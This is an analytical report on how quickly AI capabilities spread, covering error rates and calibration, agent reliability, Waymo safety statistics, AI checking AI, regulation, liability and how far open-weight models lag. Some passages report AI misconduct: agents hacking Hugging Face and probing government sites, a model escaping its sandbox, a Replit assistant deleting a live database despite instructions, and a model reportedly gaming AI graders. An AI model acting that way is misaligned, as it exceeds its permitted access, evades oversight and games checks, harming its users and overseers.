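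A firm can check only the work that an AI marks as doubtful. Suppose an AI gets 4% of payments wrong but marks a tenth of them as doubtful, and that tenth contains nine out of ten errors. Only 0.44% of the remaining payments are wrong, so the firm can stop checking them, even though the AI's overall error rate is about four times the acceptable rate.

This works only if the AI's doubts are a good guide to its mistakes. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures something close to this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions that a model may decline to answer. Its "hallucination rate" is how often a model guesses instead of declining, among the questions it doesn't answer correctly. The October results in the table come from the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November results from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

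| Model | Results published | Guessing rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | October 2026 | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | October 2026 | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | October 2026 | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | November 2026 | 59% |

Out of every 100 questions, Gemini 4 Carbon answered 58 correctly and about 5 incorrectly, and declined the other 37. Someone who believed every answer it gave would be misled by about 7% of them. If it had known just as much but guessed on half the questions it couldn't answer, 21 of its answers would have been wrong, or 27%.

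Knowing more doesn't stop a model from guessing. GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest guessing rate in the table, but Artificial Analysis found that only Claude Fable 5.2 answered a larger share of questions correctly. The rates are a poor guide to how often these models make mistakes in everyday work, because the questions are deliberately hard. In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed those that had become too easy. An AI in an accounts department can also look up a supplier's details instead of relying on memory.

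### How reliable are agents?

An agent can fail in more ways than a model that only answers questions, because it also takes actions. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents built on 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each agent made five attempts at each of 165 general tasks, such as finding information on the web and working with files, and 26 airline customer-service tasks.

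Reliability rose only slightly over those two years, although the models became much more accurate. Rabanser's reliability score combines whether an agent gets the same result each time, whether it copes with changes such as a reworded instruction, and whether its stated confidence matches its success. If an agent completes a task in a share p of its attempts, its consistency of outcome on that task is (2p − 1)², so an agent that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Even the newest models had low consistency, and larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to attempt a task.

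Rabanser and colleagues also asked the agents to rate their own confidence after each task. In recent models, the average confidence came much closer to the success rate. But a firm that wants to check only the doubtful cases needs agents to report lower confidence on the tasks they fail than on the ones they complete. Recent models had generally become better at this on the airline tasks but not noticeably on the general ones, where some of the newest had become worse.

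The reliability score leaves out accuracy by design, so an agent that fails every time counts as perfectly consistent. The error rate matters more in deciding whether an agent can work unchecked, and it may have fallen a great deal while the score barely moved. Consistency still matters because it lets a firm learn which tasks it can trust an agent with. If an agent always fails at the same tenth of its tasks, the firm can check only those, whereas it has to check everything if the failures fall on a different tenth each time. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent that fails unpredictably on 10% of its tasks may be a good assistant but unacceptable on its own, and they credit human review with the wide use of coding assistants despite their mistakes.

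Two sets of tasks are a small sample of what firms do. The newest models in the study, such as GPT-5.5, are also older than the GPT-6 models of autumn 2026, so the finding about slow progress may already be out of date. There is no sign of this in the guessing rates from October and November, however.

### Long tasks and compounding errors

A small error rate per step becomes a large one over a long task. If the steps are independent and one wrong step spoils the result, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). At 99.9% per step, it succeeds 90% of the time. To meet the accounts department's 1% threshold for the whole task, it would need to get about 99.99% of steps right.

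These figures may be too pessimistic, because real errors tend to cluster. Suppose an agent does 19 out of 20 tasks perfectly but misunderstands the other and gets a fifth of its steps wrong. Its average error rate is still 1% per step, but it completes 95% of its tasks. A benchmark that reports only the average error per step would give this agent the same score as one whose errors are spread evenly across tasks.

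Agents can also repair their own mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake in 1% of steps but notices and fixes nine out of ten, its effective error rate is 0.1%, which raises its chance of completing 100 steps from 37% to 90%. But it needs some sign that a step went wrong. Rabanser and colleagues made the agents' tools fail with a probability of 20%, and most models did almost as well as before. A failed tool usually returns an error message, so the agent can try again or find another way. Many of the same models did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the task, and a misunderstood instruction produces no error message.

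Some mistakes are also impossible to undo. Rabanser and colleagues mention an AI assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to. An agent can correct a draft payment repeatedly, but once the money has left the account, getting it back depends on the recipient.

### Why trust takes longer than reliability

An AI may be reliable enough to work unchecked long before anyone can show that it is. If its error rate is p, the chance that it completes n independent tasks without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the true rate is below p, a firm needs to see enough flawless tasks that this chance is 5% or less. That takes about 3/p tasks, where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. Showing that an error rate is below 1% therefore takes about 300 flawless tasks, and showing that it is below 0.001% takes about 300,000.

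Even an AI that is reliable enough will often fail this test. If its true error rate is 0.5%, half the threshold, it has only a 22% chance of completing 300 tasks without a mistake. A single mistake raises the number of tasks required from 300 to about 470. Someone also has to check all of these tasks, so the department keeps paying for checks it no longer needs.

How long an AI's work must be checked depends mostly on how often that work comes up. A department that makes 50 payments a day can check 300 in six working days, whereas a firm that handles one merger a month would need 25 years to check that many. Copies of an AI have an advantage over people, because a thousand offices could pool their results and reach 300 within an hour. Pooling helps only if the offices do similar work and their copies are still the same. The payments must also be different, because running one payment through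 300 copies would show very little about how the AI handles others.

Employers know roughly what clerks with the same training can do and what sort of mistakes they make, so they don't need to see 300 flawless payments from each new one. People may likewise come to need less evidence about AI as they get used to it, but developers will replace each model just as people become familiar with it.

### Driverless cars

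Driverless cars show how slowly this evidence can build up. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, reports that human drivers in those cities have 0.21 crashes involving serious injury or death per million miles. By the 3/p rule, driverless cars would have to travel about 14 million miles without such a crash to show that they do better.

Waymo began as a Google project in 2009 and opened its driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. A 2024 comparison of its crashes with those of human drivers covered 7.1 million driverless miles, half the distance the rule requires. The company therefore had to put many driverless cars on the road before it could show, by counting alone, that they caused fewer serious injuries than human drivers.

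Waymo's driverless cars now have a strong safety record. They had driven 271.3 million miles through June 2026, and Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance, which implies about three such crashes instead of about 58. It also reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury. Deaths are harder to judge. If people have a fatal crash about once in 100 million miles, which is close to the American average, a driverless fleet would need to drive 300 million miles without one to show that its rate is lower.

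A company's account of its own safety deserves some suspicion, but IIHS independently reached a similar conclusion. It counted only crashes that a person would normally report to the police, and found that Waymo's cars had 68% fewer than human drivers over about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The reduction was only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin the cars had 4% more crashes than human drivers, though the sample was small. IIHS could calculate rates only for Waymo because other companies don't publish how far their cars drive. It also doubts that the present reporting system could monitor a much larger fleet.

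Use has grown along with the evidence. Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026, its highest monthly total in the state, according to the regulator's data reported in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). That is about 51,000 rides a day, six years after the public launch in Phoenix. Building and equipping the cars also took time, so a lack of trust does not explain all of this delay.

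Good statistics don't convince everyone either. In GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often*, the head of the Governors Highway Safety Association complains that people expect driverless cars to be flawless but accept human drivers' safety record. People also seem to judge a machine partly by its most unusual accidents. eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* reports that after the cars killed some animals, residents protested and a San Francisco supervisor asked for local votes on whether to allow them.

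### Does a new version restart the count?

Strictly speaking, a new version has to build up its own record, because the 3/p rule assumes that every trial tests the same system. How much this matters depends on how fast it can do so. Waymo has reported driving more than 4 million miles a week, so a new version used by the whole fleet could cover 14 million miles in about three and a half weeks. If only a tenth of the fleet used it, the same distance would take eight months. Waymo (2026) announced in October that a new version of its Ojai vehicle would start in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Las Vegas before it spread to many more cities.

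A new version of an AI usually resembles the old one, so the old version's record is still useful, but recent language models show that not all of it can safely be carried over. GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than GPT-6 Astra did about ten weeks earlier, and Gemini 4 Carbon guesses more often than Gemini 4 Argon, although both newer models have better overall scores. Artificial Analysis also found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on its general index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it left out key facts more often. A firm that had stopped checking that kind of work would have been worse off after the upgrade.

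Developers' own results might not settle whether an AI is reliable enough to work unchecked. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* that OpenAI raised some of its published evaluation results when it launched Astra in September, and kept changing others afterwards. The corrections may have been justified, but a cautious customer would want its own figures.

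Office software is easier to retest than a self-driving car. An accounts department can keep a few thousand old payments with known answers and run every new model through them in an afternoon, whereas a car has to repeat its test miles or rely on a simulation. The old payments are an easy way to catch a model that has become worse at familiar work, but they can't show how it would handle a new kind of fraud.

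An AI that learns on the job would be harder to test for reliability, because it would keep changing after the test and no two offices would have the same version for long. A firm could let it learn for a month, freeze it, test the frozen version and use that until the next test, but the AI would then learn more slowly.

### Work that is cheap to check

An AI hardly needs to be reliable when its work is cheap enough to check. Mathematicians can write a proof in a formal language and give it to a proof assistant such as Lean, a program that verifies every step. If the program accepts the proof, the conclusion follows, whether a person or an AI wrote it. Suppose an AI's attempts succeed one time in ten, and each attempt costs $1 including the check. A correct proof then costs $10 on average, and the failed attempts do no harm.

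When c is tiny, the threshold in the formula is tiny too, so the check is never worth skipping. The AI can still run all night without anyone reviewing its work. A missing capability could therefore spread quickly in such fields even if its first version made many mistakes. A person has to check that the formal statement is the one they meant to prove, but reading one statement takes much less time than checking a long proof.

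Errors in other work may not show for years. A badly drafted contract can look fine until the parties have a dispute. If that takes three years on average, a law firm that had an AI write 300 contracts this month would have to wait until about 2030 for most of the evidence of how well it did, and would have stopped using that model long before. Errors found late also do more damage, because the same faulty clause can go into three years of contracts before anybody notices it.

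Lawyers will therefore probably keep reviewing contracts drafted by AI well after programmers and mathematicians have stopped reading most of what AI produces for them, even if the AI is as good at legal work as it is at programming and mathematics.

### Can one AI check another?

For work without a proof assistant, a firm can have a second AI check the first. Suppose the first gets 4% of payments wrong and the second misses a tenth of those errors, at random. Then 0.4% of payments are still wrong after the check, which is below the 1% threshold. The check might cost a few cents instead of $10.

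The result is much worse if the two AIs share faults. Suppose half of the first AI's errors come from a misunderstanding that the second shares, so the second never catches them. That leaves 2% of payments wrong, plus a tenth of the other 2%, or 2.2% in all. Adding a third AI with the same misunderstanding lowers the total only to 2.02%, and no number of further such checkers could bring it below 2%. Copies of one model are the most likely to share faults, but models from different developers may too, because they learn from much of the same text.

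An AI can also become good at satisfying the checker instead of the user. The commentator Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may not be what the user wanted (*Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, 2026). If he is right, the checker will approve more and more work without it getting better.

Checks with fixed answers also have problems. The airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used come from a set of 50, and other researchers had found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answers in the key. Agents' measured accuracy was considerably higher without the faulty tasks. Rabanser and colleagues also used a language model to judge whether agents had broken rules, which they list as a limitation.

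A second AI is more useful to a firm if it checks something different from the first. It could compare the payment with the delivery record instead of rereading the invoice, and the first AI's misunderstanding may not matter there. People could also check a random 1% of payments. This would cost an average of 10 cents across all payments, and in a department that made 50,000 payments a month, people would still carefully check 500 of them.

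### How machines earned trust

Long before AI, engineers had to earn trust for dangerous machines, and they couldn't do it for the most dangerous ones by counting failures. The American aviation regulator aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/p rule, showing this directly would take 3 billion flight hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

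Regulators therefore certify aircraft starting with their parts. According to Rabanser and colleagues, regulators require sensors to be tested in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration, and critical flight software to behave exactly the same way every time. The American nuclear regulator models thousands of ways a reactor could fail. Engineers can combine such evidence to estimate the whole machine's reliability because they know how the parts work together.

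Nobody can yet do this well for a large language model, whose parameters no engineer chose. Many models also don't behave the same way every time. Rabanser and colleagues turned off deliberate randomness wherever the models allowed it, and the results still varied between attempts. AI certification may therefore have to rely on trials much more than aircraft certification does. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that organisations set minimum scores for consistency and safety before an agent moves from a trial to real work. That seems practical where a mistake costs $1,000, but for losses in the millions, the number of trials needed soon becomes impossible to run.

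Insurance helped with machines that were too common, and too varied, for each owner to assess. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured. An owner didn't need to know how often boilers exploded, because the company had records from many of them and set a price. An insurer could do the same for AI, and a small firm that could not survive a single million-dollar mistake might then let an AI work unchecked for a fixed premium. (Who would have to pay without insurance is a legal question.)

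Boiler insurance worked because one explosion didn't make other boilers explode. Suppose instead that an insurer covers 1,000 offices using copies of the same AI model, and that each copy has a 1% chance of mishandling a new kind of invoice. If the copies fail independently, the insurer can expect about ten claims. If they all handle the invoice the same way, there is a 99% chance of no claims and a 1% chance of 1,000. The average number of claims is the same, but the insurer has to hold enough money for the worst case, which raises the premium.

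Physical machines can share faults too. A design flaw affects every aircraft of the same type, and CBT News mentions a string of recent recalls at Waymo. But a developer can fix every copy of a model with one update, while an airline has to bring each aircraft into a hangar. An insurer could also limit the damage by covering customers of several developers, or by requiring offices to install a new version in stages, so that the first hundred would find a serious fault before the other nine hundred had it.

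## How far can law, liability and developers' decisions delay release and use?

Developers' decisions have so far delayed AI releases by weeks or months. The law can keep an AI out of a regulated occupation such as medicine for years, but most office work has no such protection, because drafting a report or tidying a spreadsheet doesn't require a licence.

A delay can arise at any of four points.

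| Where the delay arises | Who can impose it | Example from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The developer | OpenAI stopped training its most capable models for eleven days |
| Release | The developer | OpenAI held back a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra |
| Use in a regulated occupation | Regulators, licensing boards and courts | Microsoft's diagnostic system beat doctors in simulations but still has to go through hospital trials |
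| Export | Governments | The United States restricted exports of two Anthropic models |

### Pauses in training

During a test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A source told Axios (*OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026) that the incident changed how the leading developers thought about making models more capable.

OpenAI has since paused training twice. The first pause came in August, after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an isolated testing environment (Heath, 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*). According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, the company paused both training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October because a research model had gained limited access to the internet. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed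 Government Sites* links this second pause to agents that had been probing government websites.

An eleven-day pause in training hardly matters to a process that takes years, and it does nothing to slow the spread of models that customers already have. The rules that OpenAI adopted afterwards could matter more, because they apply to every new model. A model now has to pass a review before it moves from research to use by staff, and again before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* also proposes that developers be required to document the safety of any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) before continuing it. Ideally they would write a full safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI admits that this is harder for AI, because each new level of capability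 brings behaviour that is difficult to predict.

These are mostly commitments that a company imposed on itself. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the August pause and said that developers should take as long as they need to meet reasonable safety standards. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) expresses doubt that they always will, since market pressure will partly determine how long the caution lasts.

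### Finished models that customers cannot use

On 28 September OpenAI announced that it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, which the company had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. Customers had its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, by November, so they waited about two months at most.

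A developer can also hold back some of a model's abilities. When OpenAI prepared to release GPT-6 Astra in September, it planned to let everyone use the model but to limit its strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers at first, according to Axios's *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). A developer might release on-the-job learning in the same way, allowing it for bookkeeping but not for work on computer security.

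Some models may never be released. In August, Anthropic described a "Model 2" that its staff used heavily for programming and other work, but that it had no plans to release. Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"*, 2026) that it routinely trains exploratory versions with no intention of selling them, so the decision doesn't prove that the company thought Model 2 was too dangerous.

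By November the gap between internal and public models had apparently become much wider. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people who knew about the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said that both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, that these models have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests, and that many employees no longer believe anyone can release them safely. Some think researchers can solve the problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

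Her sources are anonymous, but part of their account is public, because an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis. That model is clearly stronger at mathematics than any on sale, but it might be no better than the public models at running an accounts department.

Customers can't use a model if its developer refuses to sell access, however cheap the model is to copy. Cloud customers never receive the model itself, so the developer can release a new capability to all of them in one day, withhold it for a year, or withdraw it after release. If a missing capability first appeared in a model that its developer could not control, the developer might withhold it, and the capability might then be deployed more slowly than the aeroplane was.

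Mills describes a proposed middle course in which companies keep their strongest models internal and sell products based on them to businesses and scientists. Outsiders would get some of the benefit without free use of the model, as mathematicians already have with the Riemann proof. Anthropic warns that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and the developer's own staff could still use it.

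### Rules that require disclosure

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, imposes similar duties, with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A developer that complies with both laws can still release any model.

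These laws may cause some delay indirectly. Once a company has published its safety procedures, customers and journalists can see when it breaks them, so it has a reason to follow them even when it is in a hurry. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework (2026), published in May, explains how the company meets the Californian law and the European Union's AI Act. It applies to models OpenAI has released and, in some cases, to internal models that might get around human oversight.

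The penalties are small for companies of this size. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation. Anthropic takes in that much about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. The European law is stronger because the European Commission can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model.

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has called for binding regulation because he thinks transparency alone is no longer enough, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks*. Until lawmakers agree, the rules most able to stop an AI are older ones for particular occupations and products, such as medicine.

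### When may an AI diagnose patients alone?

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO, an AI system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and revises its diagnosis as results arrive. It correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and the internet, and 22% without them, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark*. On more typical emergency cases, the AI scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

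The gap is large, but the comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. They were generalists working alone, and in a hospital they would have sent most of the hard cases to a specialist. The cases also came from a medical journal, so each had a diagnosis worth publishing. Many people in a waiting room have nothing serious, and an AI that kept looking for a rare disease could harm them. The study did not measure whether patients got better.

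Before such a system may diagnose American patients without a doctor, it has to get through roughly four steps.

1. **Trials with real patients.** Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and doctors will assess them independently. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* adds that the researchers will test how well it sorts emergency patients by urgency. Microsoft has given no start date, and a study in which doctors see everyone can't fully show how the AI would do alone.
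2. **Authorisation as a medical device.** The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that makers sell for diagnosing disease. A law of 2016 exempts some software that only advises doctors, provided that they can review the reasons for its advice for themselves. The same AI might therefore need little or no FDA review as an adviser, but full authorisation as a replacement.
3. **Authority to practise.** State laws reserve most diagnosis and prescribing for licensed people. Either a doctor or clinic has to take responsibility for the AI's decisions, or the state has to change its law.
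4. **Payment and acceptance.** Insurers have to agree to pay for the diagnosis, and each hospital has to decide whether to allow it.

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, an AI system that checks images for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, without a doctor interpreting them. In its main trial, with 900 patients at ten clinics, it detected 87% of those who had the disease and correctly cleared about 90% of those who did not. Its maker had to test it on the kind of patients it would see, though it didn't have to be perfect. American clinics then waited until 2021 for a standard billing code for this kind of automated examination.

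MAI-DxO would have to cover hundreds of diseases instead of one. Suppose, as a guess, that its trials took two years, FDA review one year, and payment and hospital contracts three. It would reach ordinary patients after six years if the steps ran one after another, or after three if Microsoft could arrange payment and contracts during the trials and review. Faster copying would not shorten any of these steps.

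The AI would also be out of date by the end of testing. If Microsoft tested a 2027 model and finished in 2030, doctors might have access to much better models that nobody had authorised. The FDA can approve some future changes in advance if the maker describes them precisely. This would be difficult for the maker of an AI that learned on the job, since it could not know what the AI would learn.

A doctor could meanwhile let an AI question the patient and propose a diagnosis, then review its work and sign. If a full consultation takes 20 minutes and a review takes five, the doctor could deal with 96 patients in an eight-hour day instead of 24. The requirement for a human signature would limit the gain to fourfold without preventing it. (Whether anyone can properly check 96 diagnoses a day is another matter.)

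Only about one in five American workers holds an occupational licence, and many of them, such as lorry drivers and hairdressers, do physical work. Licensing can therefore greatly delay the use of AI in medicine and law without slowing its spread through most office work.

### Who pays for a wrong diagnosis?

A doctor is usually liable for malpractice if a patient is harmed because the treatment was worse than a competent colleague would have given. As long as few doctors rely on AI, a doctor who follows unusual AI advice that turns out to be wrong will have trouble defending the decision. A doctor who ignores the AI and gives the usual treatment is fairly safe. Doctors therefore have a reason to use AI mainly to confirm what they already believe, and so to give up most of its value in the cases where its advice is better than their own judgment.

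Liability could start to encourage the use of AI once it becomes common. In 1928 two tugboats without working radios missed warnings of a storm and lost their barges off the coast of New Jersey. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court held the tugs' owners responsible, although most other owners didn't supply radios either. Courts usually give more weight to customary practice in medicine, so doctors may not face this pressure until many of their colleagues use AI.

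If no doctor is involved, somebody else has to accept the risk. The maker of IDx-DR said it would take responsibility for its system's diagnoses. Whether a developer can afford that depends on the price of the service and the number of claims. If an AI got 5% of diagnoses wrong, and one wrong diagnosis in 500 led to a payment of $400,000, liability would cost an average of $40 per patient. A developer that charged $5 per diagnosis would lose money, but one that charged $60 might not.

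On the same assumptions, liability for a doctor who was wrong twice as often would cost $80 per patient. Liability should therefore eventually favour AI, if it makes fewer mistakes and courts treat both alike. The first developers have to set a price without knowing how judges and juries will decide cases, so they may prefer to sell their systems as assistants and leave the liability with the doctor.

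### Aircraft, medicines and the order of events

The Wrights flew in 1903, but Congress did not set up federal licensing of pilots and aircraft until 1926. For more than twenty years, regulation did little to slow American aviation. Many people in the industry wanted more regulation because they thought passengers would not trust aeroplanes without federal safety rules.

Medicines were at first almost as unregulated. A 1906 American law dealt mainly with false labels, so it loosely resembles today's disclosure laws for AI. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poisonous solvent, and more than 100 people died. The law had not required the company to test it for safety. Federal officials could seize the medicine only because its label was wrong, since an "elixir" was supposed to contain alcohol and this one did not. In 1938 Congress required manufacturers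 to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. In 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, Congress also required them to show that drugs worked.

An AI that diagnoses patients needs permission before its first sale because medicine is now regulated, but an AI for programming can be sold without such permission, as the aeroplane could in 1903.

That position may not last, because serious accidents can bring in strict rules quickly. The 1938 law passed about eight months after the poisonings, although similar bills had been stuck in Congress since 1933. Developers have reacted to AI incidents even faster. After the break-in at Hugging Face in July, OpenAI began to monitor its models in most internal and external uses, including all internal uses that involve tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.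 OpenAI acted without a fatal accident, but a company can drop its own rules more easily than Congress can repeal a law. If lawmakers responded to an AI disaster as they did to the elixir, a capability could spread freely through offices for two years and then require a licence.

### Can software escape regulation?

Software is in some ways harder to regulate than a drug. Customs officers can't stop a chatbot's answer at the border, and a person with chest pain can ask ChatGPT what is wrong without visiting a clinic. The FDA's rules depend largely on what a maker says its product is for, so a general chatbot can discuss symptoms without being sold as a medical device. But a hospital will want a product with official approval, because it has to consider its reputation and its insurer.

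Cloud software is also unusually easy to switch off. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were under American export limits. The Commerce Department lifted the limits on 30 June after reviewing national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and users began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). The government had to deal with only one company, whereas grounding a type of aircraft means dealing with every airline that owns one.

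Laws and developers' decisions have less control over an open-weight model. A government can order the developer to stop offering the file, but it cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded. Regulators could still forbid a hospital to use the model, so open weights help people avoid export limits and developers' decisions far more than they help them avoid medical licensing rules.

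### How quickly can the restrictions disappear?

A single developer's refusal may achieve little if a rival is willing to sell. In early 2026 Anthropic refused some military uses of its models on safety grounds. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and called the company a supply chain risk, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for classified networks. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement leaves wide room for military use. A government that kept a valuable capability out of its factories and hospitals would likewise come under pressure to allow it if another country did.

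Some of that pressure comes from business. When the American government delayed access to new models in the summer of 2026, investors and executives told Axios (*AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*, 2026) that they wanted clear rules instead of case-by-case decisions. Mark Pincus, an investor in OpenAI and Anthropic, said he supported regulation but found it hard to build anything while the requirements kept changing. But Siméon Campos, the founder of an AI start-up, warned that developers might learn to game whatever tests such rules relied on.

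Unofficial use can weaken a restriction. Workers already use AI that their firms haven't adopted, and a doctor can do the same by asking a chatbot about a difficult case. This lets AI help doctors but not replace them, since a doctor still has to make the diagnosis and sign for it.

Laws can also change quickly in an emergency. Before the Covid-19 pandemic, Medicare, the American public insurer for older people, paid for remote consultations only in limited circumstances, and most states required doctors to hold a local licence. In March 2020 federal and state authorities suspended many of these rules within weeks. Medicare patients had about 840,000 remote consultations in 2019 and 52.7 million in 2020. These consultations used ordinary video and telephone calls, so most of the earlier delay must have come from rules and habits.

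The pandemic changed where doctors could see patients, but a licensed doctor still made every diagnosis. Doctors have much more to lose from an AI that replaces them than from that change, so their professional bodies will probably resist it harder. Places with very few doctors may allow such an AI first, because many patients there would otherwise get no diagnosis.

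## How quickly can competitors reproduce an AI breakthrough?

The leading AI developers are now rarely more than a few months apart, and open-weight models trail them by roughly three to ten months, depending on the test. Competitors took years to enter the market for most physical inventions. Fast copying helps a capability spread because customers don't have to depend on one company's prices, chips or willingness to sell.

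### How long physical inventions went uncopied

*First-Mover Advantage and the Speed of Competitive Entry, 1887-1986* (Agarwal and Gort, 2001) studied 46 major new products in the United States. The time between a product's first sale and the point when later competitors began to enter the market averaged almost 33 years around 1900 and 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986. Agarwal and Gort think the main reason was that knowledge and skills began to move more easily between firms, which removed much of the pioneer's cost advantage. Growing markets also helped.

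The interval therefore shrank almost tenfold in about 75 years. If it had kept shrinking at that rate, it would be about nine months today. This estimate relies on only two averages, but it suggests that a lag of a few months in AI mostly continues a trend that began long before language models.

A rival may stay out of a market for years because it sees no profit there, so these intervals don't show how long copying itself takes. Edwin Mansfield, an economist, studied that more directly. His *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), a survey of 100 American manufacturers, found that rivals usually had detailed information about a new product within about a year. But they still had to develop their own version, build a plant and start production. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (1981), an earlier study of 48 new products by Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, found that imitators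 spent on average about 65% as much as the innovator and took about 70% as long. In about one case in seven, copying cost at least as much as inventing, often because the innovator had practical know-how that its rivals lacked.

For the aeroplane, the measured delay depends heavily on the starting date. The Wrights stopped flying between 1905 and 1908, partly to protect their invention while they looked for buyers. Wilbur Wright first flew in public in France in August 1908, with the French builder Louis Blériot in the crowd. In July 1909 Blériot crossed the English Channel in a machine that kept its balance by twisting its wings, as the Wrights' did. His crossing came more than five years after the Wrights' first flight but less than a year after Wilbur's public demonstration.

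### How to read a lag off an index

For AI, researchers usually measure how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. To measure the lag on a given day, Epoch takes the best open-weight model available and finds the last date when no closed model had scored higher.

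On Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, which combines about fifteen benchmarks, the best open-weight model in October 2026 was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, with a score of 160. GPT-5.4, released in March, scores 157, and GPT-5.5, released in April, scores 162. GLM-5.3 was therefore about level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier, which is the lag Barry gives in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

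The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up, because the scores are uncertain. For its general index, Epoch AI recalculates the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results. It counts an open-weight model as level with an older closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations. Under this generous rule, Epoch AI found that the lag averaged four months over the period from January to late May 2026. The average would be six months if the open-weight model had to have the higher score.

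A rough calculation supports the longer figure. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI finds that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, a gain of 8 points takes about seven months.

The lag also changes between releases. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from Artificial Analysis. The open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 4 November, matched a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. No better open-weight model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days. The 64-day figure is closer to an imitation lag, because it measures how long a competitor took to produce an equivalent. The 93-day figure measures how far behind users of open-weight models were on 3 December.

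The lag was longer on two other tests. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of about seven months on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests hacking skills. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* finds that GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model, was four months behind on short tasks and almost seven months behind on a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert about 20 hours.

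| Measurement | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General index, Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months on average |
| General index, Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | 4 months on average, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| Hacking tests, AISI | June 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
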